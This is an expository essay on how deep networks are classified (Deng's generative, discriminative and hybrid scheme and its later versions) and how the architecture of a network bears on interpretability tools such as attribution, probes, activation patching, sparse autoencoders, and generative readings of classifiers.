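# Taxonomies of deep learning architectures and their use for interpretability

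## What a network's architecture is, and what it means to inspect a network

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a series of simple steps. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which consists of the steps and the connections between them. An automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers that the steps use. These networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and write text, but nobody writes down the rules by which they do so. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules from the trained network. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a human can understand. These terms come from the subject at hand, so an explanation about an image would refer to patches and visible parts of objects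 rather than raw pixel values.

Researchers classify networks by their wiring and, in a separate scheme, as generative, discriminative or hybrid. How far a network's class can guide an investigator in explaining it depends on what interpretability tools require from the network. A small example is enough to introduce these tools.

### A small image classifier

A simple network might sort small greyscale photographs into cats, dogs and cars. Each photograph measures 32 pixels by 32, so the input is a list of 1,024 brightness values. The first layer has 100 units, each with its own set of numbers, called weights, one for each pixel. A unit multiplies each brightness value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. A common function changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second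 layer of 50 units does the same with the 100 activations from the first. The last layer combines those 50 activations into three scores, one for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

The whole network can be written as f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), with one function per layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes deep networks in general this way, with each layer applying a linear step and then a nonlinear one. Without the nonlinear steps, there would be no point in having several layers, because a series of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The toy classifier has 107,550 weights, while AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 62 million parameters.

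Training begins with random weights. The program runs the network on a photograph that a person has labeled, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The program then uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other photographs many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one photograph to the next. An investigator can use the same calculus on the trained network to find how the cat score would change if a single pixel grew brighter. This is also a gradient, taken with respect to the input instead of the weights.

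### Architecture, training objective and use

The terms "transformer" and "generative model" describe different aspects of a network, and neither fully specifies it. A network's architecture is the operations it applies, their order, and the connections between its units. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, which in the toy classifier is the probability of the right label. Use is what people do with the trained network, in this case sorting photographs.

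A network's wiring, objective or use can change while the other two stay nearly the same. To change the objective while barely changing the wiring, an engineer could keep the classifier's first two layers, replace the last with one that has 1,024 outputs, and train the network to reproduce the photograph it receives. Or she could change only the use by leaving the trained classifier as it is, ignoring its three scores, and using the 50 activations of the second layer as a compact description for finding similar photographs.

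Real systems also mix these properties. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that diffusion models may be built from transformers. A diffusion model produces an image or a text by removing noise over many steps, and the transformer is the architecture behind today's chatbots. Many interpretability studies of chatbots use the next word as evidence of what the model is doing. That approach does not carry over directly to a diffusion model for text, even when it is also a transformer, because it fills in several positions at once.

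The boundary can also separate studies that use similar methods because the networks they examine have different objectives. Zhang and colleagues leave generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic data, out of their survey because they differ from the usual discriminative networks. Yet they add that many studies of generative adversarial networks share ideas with the work they do cover on the meaning of hidden units.

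### What there is to look at

Anyone who can run a network can look at its inputs and outputs, and for a commercial system behind a web service, these are often all an investigator can see. They are useful evidence, but Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical behaviour may compute it differently, one from robust features of the input and the other from a shortcut. For example, if every car in the test photographs stands on tarmac, a classifier that detects tarmac will pass the test.

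An investigator with access to the network itself can calculate gradients with little computation, but in deep networks they are noisy. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, an established image classifier, and tracked the score for "barbell". The gradient of the score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did, and an explanation built directly on the gradient is noisy too.

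Activations are a network's intermediate results, and the toy classifier produces 150 of them per photograph. One way to inspect them is to go through the units one at a time and write down what each responds to. This sometimes works, because some units are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one thing. Often, though, a unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds strongly to several unrelated things. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no visual feature that anyone can find. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the network's behaviour with respect to each of the concepts it responds to.

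One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. If the second layer of the classifier has to record 200 facts about a photograph with 50 units, the facts must share units. Barez and colleagues call this only a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic units arose even when there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

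One can also inspect the weights. Each of the 1,024 weights leading into a first-layer unit corresponds to one pixel, so one can display them as an image. Deeper weights connect units to other units, and they mean little until somebody has worked out what those units respond to. Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons.

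### The basic tools

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The plainest version is occlusion. Cover one patch of the photograph, run the network again, and note how far the cat score falls: Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)), where mᵢ marks the pixels of patch i and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Repeating this across the image gives a heatmap. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, starts from a reference input x̃, such as a black image, and moves towards the real one in small steps, adding up gradients along the way:

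Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∇f(x̃ + t(x − x̃))]ᵢ dt

The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the real image and on the reference, and averaging over the path removes some of the noise. But attribution has known weaknesses. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters, which is a serious fault in a method meant to explain that network. Even a sound heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network did with them.

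Feature visualisation looks for inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) treats it and attribution as the two main threads of the young field. The investigator can search a collection of photographs, or make an image from scratch by solving x* = arg max f(x), where f is now the activation of the chosen unit. The search begins with random noise and adjusts the pixels, with the weights frozen, until the activation is high. Without constraints, this can produce unhelpful images. Zhang and colleagues recall an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that produced images resembling white noise, which networks classified as particular objects with 99.99% confidence. Practitioners therefore constrain the search. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists shifting, rotating or scaling the image before the optimisation step, penalising sharp differences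 between neighbouring pixels, and drawing the images from a separate generative network. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post that announced the article, reports that units in the image classifier GoogLeNet respond to edges in the early layers, then to textures, patterns and parts of objects in later ones. But as Samek and colleagues observe, a unit's ideal image does little to explain why the network gave a borderline photograph its label.

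A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose someone wants to know whether the toy classifier registers that a photograph was taken indoors, although it was never trained on that label. She labels some photographs herself, records the 50 second-layer activations h for each, and fits ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own parameters and g turns its raw output into a prediction. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues stress this gap and the risk that a powerful enough probe can succeed by fitting noise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for fitting noise by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much worse it does. To test whether the network uses the information, one can remove the direction the probe found from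 the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Whether the network uses the information may not matter much if the goal is only to detect the property.

Activation patching intervenes on a network by replacing an internal activation with one from another run and observing how the output changes. Most examples come from language models. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the second with a single activation copied from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "Rome".

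The sentences used in an activation patching experiment determine what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that ablation, the older technique of setting an activation to zero, disturbs everything the activation encodes, including the language, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Patching between two sentences that differ only in the landmark isolates the landmark, while patching between a sentence and its Italian translation locates the language. The findings also hold only for the kind of sentences tested.

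The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore C, but breaking A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but breaking A alone has no effect because B still works. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

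A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to deal with polysemantic units. It is a second, separate network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Dz, with few non-zero entries in z

For the toy classifier, h would be the 50 second-layer activations. D might have 400 columns, each a direction in the space of those activations, and z would hold 400 coefficients, nearly all of them zero for any one photograph. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second pushes coefficients towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that cat faces and car fronts, which share a unit, will each get their own column.

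That hope is met often enough that SAEs have become a standard tool, but Barez and colleagues list many failures. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the dictionary may rarely or never activate. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable decomposition among several. This seems right, because a list of features that changes with the random starting point is hard to call the definitive list of what the network represents.

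### Why the wiring should matter

These tools require different kinds of access to a network. For occlusion, an investigator only has to run the network, while integrated gradients also requires computing gradients. Probes, patching and SAEs require recording a vector of activations at some point inside the network, and patching also requires overwriting it. Other methods work only on networks with a particular structure. In the toy classifier, every first-layer unit draws on all 1,024 pixels, so there is no grid of activations in which each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph, and techniques that project such a grid back onto the image cannot be used. The classifier also has no attention weights and no memory that it updates from one input to the next, so methods that rely on either cannot be used.

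Wiring also affects which of a network's existing parts are sensible to interpret. In the toy classifier, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit a real division in the computation. Some architectures contain vectors that have no such function applied to them, such as the residual stream of a transformer. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate the axes of such a vector without changing the computation. Its individual coordinates therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and it is better to look for meaningful directions.

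Architecture is not decisive for every method. Almost any deep network has some layer whose activations can be recorded, so a probe or an SAE should in principle work on many architectures. However, researchers have developed and tested most current methods for analysing internal computation on transformer language models, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether the findings are specific to transformers or apply to neural networks in general.

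## The division into generative, discriminative and hybrid networks

Researchers classify networks not only by their wiring but also by what they model and their intended use. Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, proposed dividing them into generative, discriminative and hybrid networks in *Three Classes of Deep Learning Architectures and Their Applications*, a tutorial survey from 2012. The terms "generative" and "discriminative" come from statistics, where they describe two ways of building a classifier and have a more precise meaning than Deng gave them.

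### Two ways to build a classifier

Write x for an input and y for its label. A discriminative model describes p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, or maps inputs to labels without any probabilities. A generative model describes p(x,y), the probability of each combination of input and label. To classify an input with a generative model, one applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

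Suppose x = 1 when a photograph shows tarmac and y = 1 when it shows a car. The table gives the make-up of two collections of photographs.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmac and a car, p(x=1, y=1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tarmac, no car, p(x=1, y=0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A car, no tarmac, p(x=0, y=1) | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Neither, p(x=0, y=0) | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| All photographs with tarmac, p(x=1) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

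In collection A, the probability that a photograph with tarmac shows a car is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. In collection B, it is 0.60/0.80, also 0.75. Without tarmac, the probability of a car is one third in both collections. A discriminative model of this problem consists of those two probabilities, so a perfect model of A is also a perfect model of B, and nobody could tell from the model alone which collection it describes.

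A generative model contains all four entries of its table. In A, 60% of the car photographs show tarmac, compared with 90% in B. Bayes' rule gives the same probability of a car given tarmac from either table: 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.75 for A, and 0.90 × 0.667 / 0.80 = 0.75 for B. Recovering a table from the conditional probabilities also requires p(x), because they don't indicate how common tarmac is.

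The same difference appears in the training objective. The logarithm of the joint probability splits into two terms:

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Generative training maximises the whole sum, and discriminative training maximises only the first term. A table with four free entries can fit both terms perfectly. A simpler model may not fit both, and generative training can then lower accuracy on the labels to describe the inputs better.

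This difference matters for interpretation. A generative model of photographs represents what photographs of cars usually look like and whether a particular photograph is unusual. A discriminative model's output provides neither kind of information. Its internal activations may still hold information about the input beyond what is needed to predict the labels, and researchers use probes to look for it, but the training objective does not ensure that it is there.

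### When the generative classifier does better

Around 2000, most researchers thought that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that one should solve the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), tested this view on a matched pair of models, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both are linear classifiers, which get their weights in different ways but use them in the same way, adding up a weighted score for each feature of the input and choosing a label based on whether the total is above zero.

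Naive Bayes is the generative member of the pair. It counts how often each feature occurs with each label and treats the features as independent once the label is known. For n features, its score is

log [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ|y=1) / p(xᵢ|y=0)]

with the sum running from 1 to n. Logistic regression makes no attempt to describe the features. It assumes that p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−βᵀx − θ)) and adjusts the weights β and the constant θ until the predictions fit the training labels.

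With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because its error converges to that of the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes converges to a linear classifier that may not be the best. With limited data, naive Bayes can do better. If there are n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n to approach its final error, whereas naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

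Naive Bayes can learn this quickly because each of its parameters is a separate frequency. The chance that any one frequency is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples keep many more frequencies accurate. The predictions can still be wrong, because small errors in n terms can add up and change the label of an input near the boundary. Ng and Jordan therefore prove the log n result for the error only under extra conditions. It holds, for example, if the features are independent given the label and a fixed share of them carry information about it.

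They also ran both methods on 15 datasets from a public repository, averaging results across 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. The results largely matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to do better with few examples, and logistic regression tended to catch up with or overtake it as the number grew. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to overtake naive Bayes.

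Naive Bayes learns quickly because it assumes that features are independent, so its advantage cannot be assumed to hold for generative models as a class. In 1975 Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with another generative classifier and found no comparably large advantage. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's generative model estimated the correlations between all the features, which requires a number of examples at least proportional to n. The independence assumption would be badly wrong for the raw pixels of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and deep generative networks exist largely to capture such dependencies.

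### Deng's three classes

Deng defines a generative deep architecture as one intended to characterise high-order correlations in the observed data (for analysis or synthesis), the joint distribution of the data and their classes, or both. A discriminative architecture is intended to separate classes directly, often by modelling p(y|x). A hybrid architecture is also intended to separate classes, but either a generative network assists it, often substantially, or it is itself a generative model trained with a discriminative criterion.

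Deng calls these classes of architectures but defines them by purpose, without referring to which operations a network applies or which units feed which. An investigator who knows only that a network is generative in this sense therefore cannot tell whether it has a feature map or a hidden state to examine.

Deng's extended example of a generative network is the deep autoencoder, a network with several hidden layers that learns to reproduce its own input. The version of the toy classifier that reproduces its photographs is a simple autoencoder. Deng's example compresses patches of a speech spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, into a code of 312 binary values and reconstructs the patches from it. The reconstructions were more accurate than those from vector quantisation, an older compression technique, at the same code length.

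Boltzmann machines are also generative. A Boltzmann machine is a network of symmetrically connected units that switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other units. In the restricted version, visible units v hold the data, hidden units h connect only to visible ones, and every joint state has an energy:

E(v,h) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ

The parameters are w, b and a. States with lower energy are more probable: p(v,h) = exp(−E(v,h))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible state. How likely each hidden unit is to be on, given a photograph, is easy to calculate. The probability of the photograph itself is much harder to calculate because it requires Z. With 1,024 black-or-white pixels and 100 hidden units, Z is a sum over 2¹¹²⁴ states. Even after simplifying the sum as far as the restricted wiring allows, about 10³⁰ terms remain.

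Training has the same problem. Each weight update depends on the difference between how often a visible and a hidden unit are on together in the data and how often they would be on together in the model's own samples. The second quantity is infeasible to compute exactly. One-step contrastive divergence approximates it by starting from a real example, sampling the hidden units, sampling new visible units from those, and sampling the hidden units again.

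A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Engineers train the machines one at a time from the bottom up, the first on the data and each later one on the hidden-unit activations of the machine below. In the finished network, the connections between the top two layers are symmetric and those below point downward, so the network can generate data from the top down. A deep Boltzmann machine also has several hidden layers, but all its connections are symmetric.

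Deng's discriminative class includes convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many places in an image, and deep stacking networks, which he helped to develop. A deep stacking network consists of small modules, each with one hidden layer and a linear output layer that predicts the label. Each module above the lowest receives the original input and the predictions of the module below. Because the outputs are linear, the best output weights for given hidden activations H and target labels T have an exact solution, U = (HHᵀ)⁻¹HTᵀ. Engineers can compute this solution in parallel on many machines, which was difficult with the usual gradient training at the time. Deng classes recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, as generative when they predict the rest of a sequence and as discriminative when they label it.

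Deng's main example of a hybrid is an ordinary multilayer classifier whose starting weights come from a deep belief network. Another is a restricted Boltzmann machine that includes the label among its visible units and is trained to maximise the probability of the right label given the data. Speech researchers were already using "hybrid" for a neural network that passed its outputs to a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of sequences. Deng warns readers not to confuse the two uses. Today engineers also call a network hybrid when it alternates attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. "Mixed-layer model" is a clearer name for that design, which is defined by how its layers are arranged and need not use a separate generative model.

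Deng acknowledges that a two-way division into discriminative and probabilistic generative models would be natural, but rejects it for two reasons. It would leave out how much generative models can improve the training of discriminative ones, and it would exclude generative networks that are not probabilistic, such as the deep autoencoder. The second reason supports a broader definition of "generative" more than it supports a third class. The first is a good reason for a third class in a guide to building networks, but a weaker one in a guide to inspecting them. After training, a classifier that started from a deep belief network has the same wiring and the same kind of output as one that started from random weights. The hybrid label describes how engineers obtained the weights. That history could affect what the units respond to, but a reader cannot infer the effects from the label.

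*Deep Learning* (Deng and Yu, 2014) keeps the three-way scheme but shifts the definitions slightly, calling the classes unsupervised, supervised and hybrid. Unsupervised learning uses no task labels, and supervised learning uses them. This change fixed a weakness in the earlier terminology, which called some networks generative even though it is hard to draw samples from them. Examples are the original autoencoder and the sparse coding network, which represents each input with a few active elements. Deng and Yu accept that such networks are not generative in nature, but group them with generative networks because both learn without labels. The drawback is that the class now covers two properties, learning without labels and being able to produce data, which do not always occur together.

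### Easier to interpret, harder to compute with

Deng rejects the two-way division but thinks it reflects real differences. Discriminative deep networks are usually more efficient to train and test, more flexible to construct, and better suited to training a complex system as a whole. Deep probabilistic models, he writes, are "easier to interpret", and it is easier to build knowledge of a subject into them, combine them and handle uncertainty with them. However, exact inference and learning are typically intractable for complex systems, as the sum Z in the Boltzmann machine illustrates.

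This remark is an early link between the taxonomy and interpretability. Deng and Yu restate it more broadly, for deep unsupervised models and especially probabilistic generative ones. Neither version comes with an experiment comparing how well people can interpret the two kinds of network, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

The surveys offer two possible reasons for Deng's belief. Speech researchers had built generative models with a hidden layer that stood for properties resembling the movements of the mouth and tongue, and in such a model the designer decides in advance what the hidden variables mean. The book also mentions a deep belief network for images by Ranzato and colleagues, whose ability to generate data helped to show what information each layer captured and lost. A deep belief network can have this second advantage without the first, because nobody assigns meanings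 to its hidden units beforehand.

### Why hybrids needed pretraining

The hybrid class made sense in 2012 because deep classifiers had been hard to train. Training passes an error signal backwards from the last layer to the first, and each layer multiplies the signal by its weights and by the slope of its nonlinear function. The slope of the logistic function, then a common choice, is at most one quarter. If the weights are close to one, ten layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its original size, so the first layers hardly learn. Deng also blames poor local optima, which are weight settings that are far from the best but that no small change improves.

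In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced an efficient way to train deep belief networks one layer at a time. Each layer learns from the layer directly below it, so no signal has to travel through the whole stack. Researchers then found, with some surprise, that the resulting weights were a much better starting point for a classifier than random ones. The procedure had two stages:

1. Pretraining: train a deep belief network on inputs without labels.
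2. Fine-tuning: copy its weights into a classifier of the same shape, add a layer for the labels, and train the whole network on labelled examples.

For a while, people used the name "deep belief network" for both the generative model and the discriminative classifier initialized from it, which blurred the difference between the two.

Deng and Yu give two explanations for the benefit of pretraining. One is that it helps optimisation by placing the weights in a region from which gradient descent can reach a good solution. The other is that it acts as a regulariser, a prior that favours some functions over others and so helps to prevent the classifier from memorising a small set of labelled examples. If the benefit comes from optimisation, better ways of starting and training a network should be enough to replace pretraining, whereas if it comes from regularisation, more labelled data should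 reduce the need for it. Deng and Yu cite a study by Erhan and colleagues as evidence for both explanations.

Engineers soon learned to choose the scale of the random starting weights more carefully and began using other nonlinear functions. One of these functions sets negative sums to zero and has a slope of one for positive sums, so it does not shrink the signal there. Engineers also began to pretrain with labels. They trained a network with one hidden layer, inserted a new hidden layer below the output, trained again, and repeated this until the network was deep enough. According to Deng and Yu, this worked better than unsupervised pretraining when labelled data were abundant. By 2014, engineers with enough data could train a deep classifier from carefully scaled random weights, without any pretraining.

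Generative pretraining still improved results on some tasks, especially those with small datasets. Ng and Jordan found a similar pattern, in which a generative objective helps most when labels are scarce, but their proof concerns linear classifiers and does not explain the behaviour of deep networks. For large labelled datasets, the original reason for a separate hybrid class had mostly disappeared within a few years of the scheme's publication.

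### Later versions of the scheme

*Deep Learning* (Sarker, 2021), an overview of the field, nevertheless uses the three classes as its main taxonomy and takes its descriptions of the discriminative and generative classes almost unchanged from Deng's work. The discriminative class contains multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks like the toy classifier, along with convolutional and recurrent networks. The generative class contains autoencoders, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks. It also includes generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples, and self-organising maps, which arrange similar data points near each other on a grid. Neither list includes the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

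The meaning of "hybrid" changed much more. For Sarker, a hybrid typically combines two or more basic deep models, or joins a deep model to a classifier that is not deep. One of his examples, a deep belief network followed by a multilayer perceptron, would also have been a hybrid under Deng's definition. But Sarker also counts a convolutional network combined with a long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network. Deng would have called that combination discriminative if both networks were trained only to predict labels, because neither would be generative. The same is true of a convolutional network followed by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Sarker's hybrids need not be for classification, although he notes that most published ones are.

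A reader who sees "hybrid" in a survey therefore has to check which definition applies before drawing conclusions about the network. Deng uses the term for a relationship between a generative model and a discriminative goal. In Sarker's sense, it may mean only that the system has several parts, and an investigator would then need to know what each part is and where one passes its results to the next.

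Sarker also repeats the view that discriminative models outperform generative ones on supervised tasks, but omits the qualification about sample size that Ng and Jordan's results make necessary. When he compares methods by interpretability, he contrasts deep learning as a whole, which he describes as a black box, with rule-based methods whose decisions people can read as if-then statements. He does not use Deng's contrast between more and less interpretable deep networks there.

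Some more recent surveys still have separate headings for supervised and generative networks, but they differ over what belongs under each. Transformers may appear beside convolutional networks as supervised models or have their own section, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often forms another branch. Other surveys do not use the three classes. *A Comprehensive Review of Deep Learning* covers convolutional and recurrent networks as foundational models, then transformers, generative adversarial networks, capsule networks and graph neural networks as recent architectures. That list is closer to a classification by wiring, but not purely one, because a generative adversarial network is defined by the contest between two networks during training, and either network can be built from convolutional layers.

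## Networks that fit more than one class

Deng's use of the word "architectures" for classes that he defines by purpose invites an objection:

1. A taxonomy of architectures should sort networks by their wiring.
2. The generative, discriminative and hybrid classes sort networks by what they model and for what use.
3. Networks with the same wiring can differ in what they model and how people use them.
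4. Therefore the three classes do not sort architectures.

Deng states that he groups networks by intended use. On that reading, the objection shows only that "architectures" was a poor word for the title. The word was also less misleading in 2012 than it would be now. Engineers then often built Boltzmann machines or autoencoders to model data and convolutional or fully connected classifiers to predict labels, so a network's class was a reasonable indication of how its units were connected.

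The reply leaves two problems unresolved. Later writers have blurred what the classes are based on. *Three Dimensional Deep Learning Approach for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ben Hamida, Benoit and colleagues, 2018), for example, presents the same three classes as a division by "architectures, aims and techniques", as if these three criteria always went together. More seriously, a scheme based on use should at least give each network one class, but several common networks fit two, and some change class without any change to their weights.

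### Recurrent networks and adversarial pairs

Deng lists recurrent networks as both generative and discriminative. At each step, a simple recurrent network updates a hidden state, hₜ = g(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), and computes an output from it. The update rule is the same in both classes, but the training objective differs. If the output is a prediction of the next character in a text, training maximises the sum of log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) over the text. This sum is the log probability of the text given its first character, so the network is a generative model of the text and can produce new text by sampling one character at a time. If the output is a sequence of speech sounds, training maximises log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₘ), and the network is discriminative.

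Listing a network in two classes is inconsistent only if the entries are designs rather than trained networks. But Sarker lists recurrent networks as discriminative, as do Ben Hamida and colleagues, and a reader who relied on either list would wrongly classify a recurrent language model as discriminative.

Generative adversarial networks cause open disagreement. A generator G turns random numbers z into an artificial photograph, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a photograph is real. The discriminator's weights move to raise the following quantity, and the generator's weights move to lower it:

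E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Sarker classifies generative adversarial networks (GANs) as generative, and Ben Hamida and colleagues classify them as hybrid, though they agree on how the networks work. Deng's strict definition supports Sarker, because it requires a hybrid's goal to be discrimination, whereas a GAN uses its discriminator to improve the samples it generates. However, Deng also described hybrids more loosely, as architectures that comprise or make use of both generative and discriminative components, and Ben Hamida and colleagues use nearly the same words.

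An investigator has to classify the two networks of an adversarial pair separately, although they are less different than their names suggest. The generator produces photographs but gives no probability for a given photograph. The discriminator is an ordinary two-class classifier, but its output carries information about probabilities. If real and generated photographs are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), so an output of 0.8 means that the photograph is four times as probable under the real data as under the generator. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) uses this link by setting the probability that an example is real to σ(−E(x)), where σ is the logistic function and E is an energy like that of a Boltzmann machine. Learning the energy then amounts to training a classifier to separate real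 examples from another network's samples.

### A classifier that is also a model of its inputs

An ordinary classifier can receive two labels without a second network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the usual last step of a classifier, the softmax. It turns the scores f_y(x), also called logits, into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x)

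They then read the same scores as negative energies, E(x,y) = −f_y(x), which defines a joint model of inputs and labels:

p(x,y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

As in a Boltzmann machine, Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the labels gives a model of the inputs alone:

p(x) = Σₖ exp f_k(x) / Z

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the softmax. So the scores that define a discriminative model also define a generative one, as long as Z is finite.

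Suppose a classifier with two labels gives one photograph the logits (2, 0) and another the logits (12, 10). The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2 in both cases, so the first label gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 for both photographs. If the network is read as a generative model, log p(x) equals the log-sum-exp of the logits, log Σₖ exp f_k(x), minus the constant log Z. The log-sum-exp is 2.13 for the first photograph and 12.13 for the second, so the second is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first under this model.

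Ordinary training does not influence that factor of 22,000. Adding any function c(x) to all the scores for an input leaves p(y|x) and the loss unchanged, but it multiplies p(x) by exp c(x), up to the constant. Similarly, one discriminative model fitted both photograph collections A and B, even though their data differed. A standard classifier has the form of a generative model, but its training objective does not make the densities match the data. Grathwohl and colleagues' claim to have found a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model therefore seems too strong.

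They therefore train the densities too, by maximising log p(y|x) + log p(x) in what they call a joint energy-based model. The second term raises the log-sum-exp on real photographs and lowers it on photographs sampled from the model. To get a sample, the program starts from noise and repeatedly moves the pixels towards lower energy, with a little fresh noise at each step:

x ← x − (η/2) ∇E(x) + noise, where E(x) = −log Σₖ exp f_k(x)

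The joint model classified 92.9% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the joint model was also less accurate (72.2% compared with 74.2%), but its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the standard network was highly overconfident.

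The results for recognising unfamiliar photographs are more mixed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown photographs of house numbers, the joint model's density scored 0.67 and the standard classifier's top probability scored 0.93. On celebrity faces, the joint model did better, with 0.75 to the classifier's 0.62. Glow, another kind of generative network, scored 0.05 on the house numbers because it nearly always rated them more probable than photographs like those it was trained on. A model of p(x) estimates how unusual an input is, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

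### Classifying with an image generator

Conversely, a network that engineers trained to produce images can classify them. By Bayes' rule, if all labels are equally common, the most probable label is the one with the highest p(x|y). A diffusion model does not give this probability exactly, but its denoising error approximates it:

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − E[wₜ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y, t)‖²]

The program adds random noise ε to the photograph at noise level t to get xₜ. The network predicts that noise given a candidate label such as "cat", and wₜ sets how much the error at each noise level counts. The program repeats this many times with different noise for every candidate label, then picks the label with the lowest average error. Deng notes that Bayes' rule can turn a generative architecture into a discriminative one in this way. But then Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, is generative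 when an illustrator makes images with it and discriminative when a researcher uses the same weights to classify photographs.

The network is the same in both uses, so its intended use is a poor guide to what it contains. The training objective may be a better guide. Researchers have tested this by comparing what generative and discriminative classifiers rely on.

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compares how people and models classify images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%. The image generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti scored 99%, 93% and 92%, while a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, scored 21%. The best discriminative model, a transformer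 with 22 billion parameters, scored 87%.

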